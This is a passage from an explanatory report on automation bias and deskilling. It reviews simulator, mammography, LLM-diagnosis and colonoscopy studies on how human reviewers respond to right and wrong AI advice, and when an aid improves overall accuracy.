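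0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 77 percent

If the reviewer can't investigate further and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, following the aid is the better policy. Over 1,000 cases, a reviewer who always followed it would make 50 errors, and one who always trusted their own reading would make 150. But in about 42 of those 50 errors, the first reviewer would have followed advice that contradicted their own reading. A researcher who counted only those cases would conclude that the reviewer had automation bias, even though they were using the better policy.

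The answer reverses if the contrary evidence is more reliable than the aid. If the reviewer's reading is right in 99 percent of cases, the chance that the aid is right in a disagreement falls to 16 percent. In Skitka's simulator the gauges were always right and the students knew it, so following the aid against a gauge they had read was always a mistake. Following the aid without looking at the gauge could have been reasonable, because about 94 percent of its instructions were correct and every glance took attention from the joystick. The experiment set no penalty for a wrong button press, so we can't tell whether the glance was worth the lost attention.

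The right decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ignoring a real engine fire is ten times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, shutting down is the better choice whenever the chance of a fire exceeds 1 in 11. Every pilot in the 1998 study could in principle defend the shutdown on that basis, but they had said a message alone was not enough, and most of them remembered more than a message. A pilot who had knowingly gambled would presumably remember acting without confirmation.

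In other cases the person has little evidence to check the advice against. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, and after a period without mistakes it recommended one that would send an aircraft into the path of another. The usual radar display shows aircraft from above, so controllers could not easily see a conflict created by a climb or descent. Half of the participants also had a side view showing altitude. The first bad recommendation worsened performance considerably among participants without the side view, and much less among those with it.

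It would be unfair to call the first group biased, since they couldn't easily see the evidence against the advice. Wickens calls the side view a form of transparency, by which he means showing what the automation is doing and the data it uses. Seeing the data is probably more important for a reviewer, because a clear explanation of a bad recommendation can still leave out the aircraft that the automation missed.

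Alberdi and colleagues argue that an aid can cause errors even in people who do not defer to it. If an aid produces many false prompts, examining them leaves less time to search for things the aid missed. An aid can also change how strong the evidence must be before a person acts. Someone who would raise the alarm over a borderline sign when working alone may wait to see whether the aid flags it too, and let it pass if it doesn't. That person has weighed the sign, but against a higher threshold. Neither more careful checking nor a warning against complacency would correct this error.

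*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias more broadly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The paper covers organisations as well as individuals, and looks for causes in the user, the technical design and the organisation. This definition suits a safety investigation, which has to consider everything that led to a bad decision. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular reviewer reasoned badly, because it doesn't distinguish a person who ignored the evidence from one who never had any. Mosier and Skitka's definition is better for that, but to apply it you need to know what the reviewer looked at and how they interpreted it.

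### Wrong advice, missing advice and how much the aid does

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a process control simulation. An aid gave them correct advice for several trials, then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. Missing advice mainly slowed participants down.

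This seems to conflict with the multiple-display experiment described earlier, in which people overlooked the automation's misses more often than its false alarms. The tasks probably explain the difference. Someone who expects a diagnosis and doesn't get one can see that the aid has failed and starts work on the problem, but someone who expects an alarm only when there is trouble can't tell whether the aid has failed or nothing is wrong. Missing advice is therefore likely to be less dangerous than wrong advice when the reviewer already knows there is a case to decide, and more dangerous when the aid also determines which cases the reviewer notices.

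How much of the decision the aid takes over may also matter. Wickens compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, some participants steered by a guidance line on the screen, while others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The line was correct for six runs, but on the seventh it led into a table, and the hazard warning failed too. Performance was better with the autopilot while the line was correct, but the autopilot did more harm when the line was wrong. The guidance line alone gave part of the benefit and did little harm when it failed.

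Sarter and Schroeder had found something similar with icing. Wrong information did more harm when the display showed pilots what to do (a command display) than when it showed them where the ice was (a status display). But a later attempt to replicate the result for command displays failed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch also found that people followed wrong diagnoses regardless of how much else their aid did. A status display may leave the person more to work out only if the status doesn't make the right action obvious. For example, an instruction to close a valve adds very little if the operator has already been told that the valve is leaking.

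Most of this evidence comes from students or small groups of pilots in simulators, where researchers can introduce several failures in an hour without endangering anyone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in experts as well as novices, so professional experience does not remove the problem. But the error rates of 65 and 89 percent come from particular tasks and displays, so they are not reliable estimates for a hospital or a benefits office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that, with current AI systems, the strength of the effect varies with the task, the design of the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

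## Wrong advice in medical diagnosis

Medical studies are a better guide for hospitals than cockpit simulators, because they can test qualified readers on real scans whose diagnoses the researchers already know. The early studies examined software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) and left the diagnosis to the reader. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that, of the cancers the software left unmarked, readers detected 46 percent without the software and 21 percent with it.

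Readers using the software may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, or they may have seen something faint and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This favours the first explanation, although the shorter looks may partly be a result of the decision, because people look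 longer at something once they suspect it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few to show how large the drop would be in ordinary screening.

### Wrong grades for mammograms

Some newer systems propose a grade for the whole mammogram rather than only marking an area, which exposes readers to commission errors as well. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

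| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would grade about 25 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one 28 or 29. Someone who copied every suggestion would get 28 right. The inexperienced group did worse than the system they were supposed to check because they accepted most of its errors and rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions.

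A wrong grade doesn't always show that the radiologist deferred to the AI, because BI-RADS has several categories and the radiologist could have rejected the suggested grade and chosen another wrong one. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been hard to grade without a suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues report no unaided readings, so the fall from 79.7 to 19.8 percent is the difference between readings with right advice and readings with wrong advice, and we can't compare either with readings made without advice.

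The AI system was also fake. The researchers chose its suggestions, and Sánchez points out that their error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment may understate or overstate how easily radiologists are misled in practice. Radiologists who kept noticing errors may have become warier than they would be in a clinic, where a long run of good suggestions could make them more trusting. But no patient depended on these readings, and radiologists may look harder when one does. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

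### Advice from language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can propose a diagnosis and explain it in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of how physicians respond when that advice is wrong. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, and all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

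The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound recommendations, it was right in only about 62 percent of the others. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so accuracy presumably fell further among those who did.

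Correct advice can improve decisions just as clearly. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient describing chest symptoms. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, and after each answer they received advice from GPT-4 and could change it. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 percent among those who saw a white man playing the patient, and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black woman.

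Much of the gain came from the first question. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12 percent of the physicians chose it at first. Most preferred to arrange a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have supported the mistake most physicians had already made. The physicians' willingness to revise their answers raised their scores, but it could have lowered them if the trial had included wrong advice. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

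*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, tested whether physicians diagnose better when GPT-4 is available. Physicians with conventional resources scored 74 percent, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. As Sánchez notes, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same cases. These physicians had to question the model themselves, whereas the chest-pain trial showed physicians a prepared answer for the first two questions. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers did not measure either.

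Sánchez suggests another reason why accurate advice may help little with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this idea directly. If it is right, physicians often could not tell good advice from bad with reasonable effort, so they would both reject good advice and accept bad advice.

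### Separating deference from shared mistakes

Someone who gives the same wrong answer as an aid might have given it without the aid. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested for this by running the aid even when physicians could not see it. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The aid listened to each conversation and, in a random selection of consultations, displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the aid.

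Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in an estimated 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant visible and 62.3 percent with it hidden. This comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit, because the researchers chose difficult cases and didn't let the physicians look anything up. Showing the assistant also made consultations about 11 percent longer.

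When the assistant's suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, physicians still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40 percent. Physicians and the assistant therefore probably made most of the matching errors independently. Without the hidden condition, researchers might have attributed all 29 matches to automation bias. The difference of about 17 points between the two conditions could be chance, since the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points.

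The published counts also show roughly how often physicians got their first diagnosis right. The figures in the table depend on the assumption that the researchers counted the physician's and the assistant's diagnoses as matching whenever both were right.

| Assistant's suggestion | Correct when hidden | Correct when visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| **Wrong** | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
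| **All consultations** | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

Seeing the suggestion appears to have raised accuracy by about 18 points when the suggestion was right and lowered it by about 18 points when it was wrong. Accuracy rose overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The numbers are small, and the overall rise in correct first diagnoses was not statistically significant, but the pattern explains how a trial can find an average benefit from an aid that also causes errors.

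### How accurate an aid has to be

Let *r* be the share of cases in which the aid is right. Let *a* be the reviewer's accuracy when the advice is right, *b* their accuracy when it is wrong, and *u* their accuracy without the aid. With the aid, the reviewer's average accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. This is higher than *u* when

*r* > (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, *a* is 79.7 percent and *b* is 19.8 percent. Their unaided accuracy is unknown, so suppose it is 70 percent. To improve on that, the aid has to be right in more than (70 − 19.8) / (79.7 − 19.8), or about 84 percent of cases. An aid that was right in 80 percent of cases would make these radiologists less accurate, even though it was more accurate than they were. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed unaided accuracy. It would be just over 67 percent if they were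 right 60 percent of the time without help, and about 92 percent if they were right 75 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest, which may be false. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists, working alone, would have graded only 40 percent of those cases correctly and 70 percent of the others. Wrong advice would then lower their accuracy by about 20 points instead of 50, and the aid would help if it was right in more than 68 percent of cases. In the Madrid simulation, physicians working without the assistant made a correct first diagnosis in 30 percent of the cases it got wrong and 64 percent of the others.

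The assumption is unnecessary where researchers have measured unaided accuracy both on cases where the advice is right and on cases where it is wrong. If right advice raises accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, the aid improves overall accuracy when *r*, the share of cases where the advice is right, is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*).

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) gives such figures for radiographers, who take X-rays. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each looked for injuries and other abnormalities in up to three examinations of the arm or hand. They first answered without help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. Wrong feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers'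 by 4.3, while correct feedback raised it by 13.0 and 14.7 points respectively. The table also includes figures for the Madrid physicians, calculated from the counts above.

| Reviewers | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Aid helps if right in more than | Aid was right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student radiographers** | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 42% | 57% |
| **Qualified radiographers** | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 23% | 57% |
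| **Family physicians** | 18 points | 18 points | 51% | 62% |

As the formula predicts, all three groups were more accurate on average with the aid, even though the researchers had chosen the AI partly because it was poor. The students gained 4.4 points overall and the qualified radiographers gained 7.5. (These totals fit an aid that was right on 13 of the 21 examinations, although Rainey and colleagues give 12.)

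However, the students initially answered a yes-or-no question correctly only about half the time, so they had a lot of room to improve. Many participants viewed the images on a phone. Participants also gave their unaided answers for each image but their final answers for the whole examination, so some of the gain may have come from seeing all the images together. Before they saw any feedback, the radiographers had done better on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right, the opposite of what happened in Madrid. The cases an aid gets wrong are evidently not always the ones people find hard, particularly when the aid is poor.

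A more accurate aid may help less than the formula suggests, because people may check it less, which lowers *b*. If *b* fell from 19.8 to 10 percent for the inexperienced radiologists, for example, the accuracy they needed from the aid would rise from 84 to 86 percent. Average accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan.

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that an AI system can help on balance. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced their reading workload by 44 percent. Fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference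 could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

This result is compatible with the drop in detection that Taib and colleagues found for cancers the AI missed. Suppose an aid marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection of the other 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in that study. Readers then miss about three cancers they would have found without the aid. If the marks help them find ten more of the 90 marked cancers, they find about seven more overall. The programme is better with the aid, but the three women whose cancers the readers now miss are worse off, and a trial that compares only totals can't identify them.

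### What expertise protects against

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to the mammography results, with the three groups within 3 percentage points of each other. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about 26 percentage points better than the inexperienced ones, but still graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to tests a patient doesn't need.

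The radiography study suggests that experienced people are more selective about following the AI, not just more resistant to it. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 33 percent of the time and qualified radiographers 19 percent. Yet when the AI was right, the qualified radiographers gained slightly more than the students, which would be unlikely if they had simply ignored it. This is only suggestive, because the two groups' accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

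Experts may still need a better aid than beginners do, because they have more accuracy to lose. If we assume that the very experienced radiologists were right 80 percent of the time without help and the inexperienced ones 70 percent, the aid would have to be right in about 94 percent of cases to improve the very experienced group's average, and 84 percent to improve the inexperienced group's. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant raised accuracy by an estimated 35 points among the physicians who did worst without it, and made no clear difference to those who did best. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the physicians on the same unaided consultations that they then compared with the assisted ones. A physician who did badly by chance without the assistant would look weak and then seem to improve with it, so the real difference between the groups' gains is probably smaller.

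Knowing about AI is different from medical expertise. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed teaching users how a system produces its recommendations as one way to reduce automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a broadly similar course, but flawed recommendations still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. The programming experiment described earlier also hints that knowing about AI may not help, since skilled programmers found more of the planted defects but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

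Physicians may follow incorrect advice from people as well as from machines. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A hospital that replaced the software's advice with a trusted colleague's might therefore see some of the same errors.

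Expertise probably helps least when the aid fails to mark something. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study had the skill to recognise most of the cancers the AI missed, but they spent less time looking at those cancers when they used the AI.

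## How long use affects skill and judgement

The breast-screening readers still had their skill when they worked without the AI, but years of working with an aid might erode it. This loss, called deskilling, can affect anyone who learned a skill before the aid arrived. A trainee who has always had the aid may never acquire the skill, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls never-skilling. The same paper describes mis-skilling, in which physicians uncritically absorb a system's output. A mis-skilled physician would tend to repeat the aid's mistakes instead of catching them.

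### What happens when the aid is off

While the aid is on, it is hard to tell whether a person has stopped looking or can no longer recognise what they see, because either way they miss what the aid misses. Switching the aid off should distinguish the two. It should also reveal people who still have the skill but have got used to waiting for a prompt.

| | Performance with the aid off | After some time without it |
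|---|---|---|
| **Attention lapses only while the aid is on** | As good as before the aid arrived | No change |
| **Habit of waiting for prompts** | Worse than before | Recovers quickly |
| **Deskilling** | Worse than before | Recovers slowly, with practice |
| **Skill never acquired** | Worse than people who trained without the aid | Improves only through learning |

The first three rows require a measurement from before people began using the aid. People who trained with the aid have no such baseline, so researchers have to compare them with people at the same career stage who trained without it.

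### The Polish colonoscopy study

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

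*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

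The endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were rare enough that a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed in the same months. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result,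 but the researchers didn't know how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, or why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Data from similar centres that had no AI during those months would have shown whether detection fell there too.

The decline was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male endoscopists' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. On these figures, the five women accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues note that the centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by an ordinary one. That could explain the overall fall only if the four centres combined had an unusually good autumn.

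Examinations with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, also below the original 28.4 percent. The lower rate could mean that the endoscopists had become worse and the AI made up part of the loss, but it could equally mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if the AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone probably didn't affect the endoscopists' skill, because people with so much experience were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the endoscopists were unlikely to lose a skill they had practised for decades. The researchers suggest that endoscopists used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like a habit of waiting for prompts than a loss of skill. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their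 eyes less when using AI.

In a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists may spend less effort searching each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but it should have improved some other result, and the study's figures for advanced adenomas did not improve.

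### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows the share of their 5,013 examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas.)

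| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The change in the experienced group could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

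Both results can be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is gone, as one would expect of a habit. The Norwegian measure also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in detecting only those.

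The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI. It made no detectable difference to their results while it was on, so removing it may have been a weak test for loss of skill. In the inexperienced group, about 17 months passed between the first and third phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite evidence that trainees' detection rates change little after about 300 colonoscopies, so this is less of a concern for those who had already done that many. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

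A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish design because it measured examinations done without AI after the hospital had introduced AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline, and the endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But people improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could have outweighed some harm from the AI.

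### People who trained with the aid

The physician Grover describes on his blog what never-skilling might look like in colonoscopy. A trainee who has nearly always had the software would rarely search a screen unaided, might not develop a systematic way of searching, and would judge the quality of an examination by what the software marks. He adds that definitive data are lacking. The Norwegian trial doesn't provide them, because even its inexperienced participants had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

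The one direct comparison, however, favoured training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each endoscopist's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the other group in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5 against 7.1 percent).

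The gap in adenoma detection is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients makes it look, because it comes from only six endoscopists. Detection rates vary a lot among trainees whatever their training, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which the rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. If the standard deviation between individual endoscopists were 5 points, two groups of three, chosen at random and trained identically, would differ by 5 points or more about one time in five. Nobody assigned the six endoscopists to their training at random, and they may also have had different mentors.

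The result is therefore weak evidence that AI improves training, but it counts against the idea that training with AI must leave people unable to work without it. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to inspect each marked area and decide whether the software was right. If so, an aid that supplies a finished diagnosis may not have the same benefit, since it leaves the trainee less to work out.

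### Pilots, and what people report about themselves

In the same correspondence as the letter on skill reallocation, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compare their result with aviation, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has reduced pilots' manual flying skills. Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss for plant operators. Aviation may be a poor guide to colonoscopy, because a pilot using an autopilot stops making the control movements, whereas an endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and watches every image. Manual flying skill also matters mainly when a pilot has to take over. A pilot who flies badly by hand could still be good at noticing that the autopilot is on the wrong course.

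Evidence about other professions is often self-reported. In a survey of US health-care workers described by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the same risk. One participant in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey on remote emergency care, wrote that AI "makes tele-emergency physicians lazy and causes them to lose skills". These answers measure concern about skill loss, but nobody tested whether the respondents' skills had declined.

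People may also fail to notice a real loss of skill. Across the four Polish centres, each endoscopist did about 34 examinations without AI in the later three-month period. At that volume, a fall of 6 percentage points means finding adenomas in about two fewer patients, which is hard to notice without keeping count. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who works at one of the centres. The programmers who submitted faulty code with high confidence also misjudged how well they had done.

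### How lost skill could lead to more reliance

Deskilling could reinforce itself. A reviewer who relies on an aid practises less and becomes worse at catching its errors. If fewer errors are discovered, the aid seems more reliable, and the reviewer relies on it more.

The earlier model of what a check is worth shows how this could work. In that model, 2 percent of the aid's outputs were wrong, an uncaught error cost 500 and a check cost 5. The table compares a reviewer's results when they catch 80 percent of the errors and when, after their skill has declined, they catch 40 percent. They check all 1,000 cases each time.

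| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs** | 20 | 20 |
| **Errors caught** | 16 | 8 |
| **Errors that get through** | 4 | 12 |
| **Error rate as the reviewer sees it** | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| **Average saving from a check** | 8 | 4 |
| **Cost of a check** | 5 | 5 |

The aid hasn't changed, but the reviewer now notices half as many errors and may conclude that the aid has improved. Even a reviewer who knew the true error rate would have less reason to check, because checking now catches too few errors to justify the effort. If the reviewer then stops checking, all 20 errors get through and the reviewer loses what practice remained. Telling the reviewer to check more would not solve this, since checking won't be worth the effort until the skill returns.

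Researchers have studied parts of this loop, but none of the studies described here followed the same people all the way round it.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Using the aid reduces unaided search** | Readers and endoscopists look around less while the aid is on | That this persists over years |
| **Less search reduces skill** | A fall in Poland, and no clear lasting change in Norway | That the AI caused the Polish fall, and that skill declined rather than effort |
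| **Less skilled people catch fewer errors** | Inexperienced radiologists and beginner programmers did worse than experts | That an expert who loses skill comes to resemble a beginner |
| **Missed errors stay hidden** | A poor system remained in use in hospitals | That declining skill helps to hide such errors |
| **A good record increases reliance** | Some simulator studies found less effective monitoring of consistent automation | That this happens over years of real work |

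The evidence on hidden errors comes from software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the system before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians see one patient at a time, so they could not easily notice how often it was wrong. The case shows only that errors can stay hidden, because nothing suggests that the clinicians had lost any skill.

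Deskilling could also lead an organisation to overrate an aid, because it lowers the unaided performance that the aid is compared with. A Polish centre that compared days with and without AI after its introduction would have credited the AI with a gain of about 3 percentage points (25.3 against 22.4 percent), though a difference that small could be chance. It would have missed that both figures were below the 28.4 percent recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, by comparing it with endoscopists whom AI had already made worse.

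The last step of the loop isn't inevitable either. People sometimes rely on an aid less over time, as the judges discussed in "When a reviewer should overrule a score" did.

### Whether the loss matters if the aid is always there

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist says that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways and that society has mostly benefited, although he thinks a machine that weakens attention and reasoning may be different. By the same argument, how well doctors find adenomas without AI doesn't matter if patients always get AI assistance and it finds more of them.

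The possibility of an outage is a weak reason to worry about lost unaided skill in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's detection rate rises from 28.4 to 36.5 percent with the aid, while its unaided rate falls to 22.4 percent. The clinic would still find adenomas in more patients than before if the aid worked in more than 43 percent of examinations, and it could postpone most examinations during an outage. This calculation depends on the gain being real. If the clinic's rate with the aid were 25.3 percent, as in the Polish study, it would find adenomas in fewer patients than before even if the aid never failed.

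Outages matter more where the work can't wait. A pilot or an emergency physician who loses the aid has to carry on immediately without it, possibly in the same conditions that caused it to fail.

A change in cases can also leave staff with an aid that is available but of little use. In the first phase of the Norwegian trial, about a quarter of the inexperienced endoscopists' patients had inflammatory bowel disease. Pedersen and colleagues warn that abnormal tissue can look different in these patients and that the software may not detect it because of the images it was trained on. If a clinic began to see more such patients, the software would still run normally but might miss more growths. Staff notice an outage and can take precautions, but here they would have no warning that they needed to rely on their own skill.

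Losing a skill to automation matters most when the person's job is to catch the aid's errors. A radiologist who must override wrong diagnoses needs the skill every day, even when the aid is working normally. Losing the ability to do arithmetic matters less, because nobody is employed to check a calculator's sums. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre makes the related point that a biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". A hospital could accept the loss of skill if it had good evidence that the aid was safe without supervision, but it couldn't then count the radiologist as a safeguard.

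For this reason, van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, although they don't regard reallocating skill as harmful in itself. They also propose regular practice with the AI off. If the AI helps, practising without it on real patients deprives some of them of its benefit, but the letter also allows for simulation. Simulated examinations could test the skill a reviewer needs by including growths that the software is known to miss.

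## What a confidence score says and what it leaves out

A confidence score is a number or label that gives a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. It could help a reviewer who has time to check only some outputs choose which ones. In the radiography study described earlier, the AI gave a percentage with its diagnosis. If such percentages are dependable, a reviewer can spend less time on outputs at 99 percent and more on those at 60.

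### Where the number comes from

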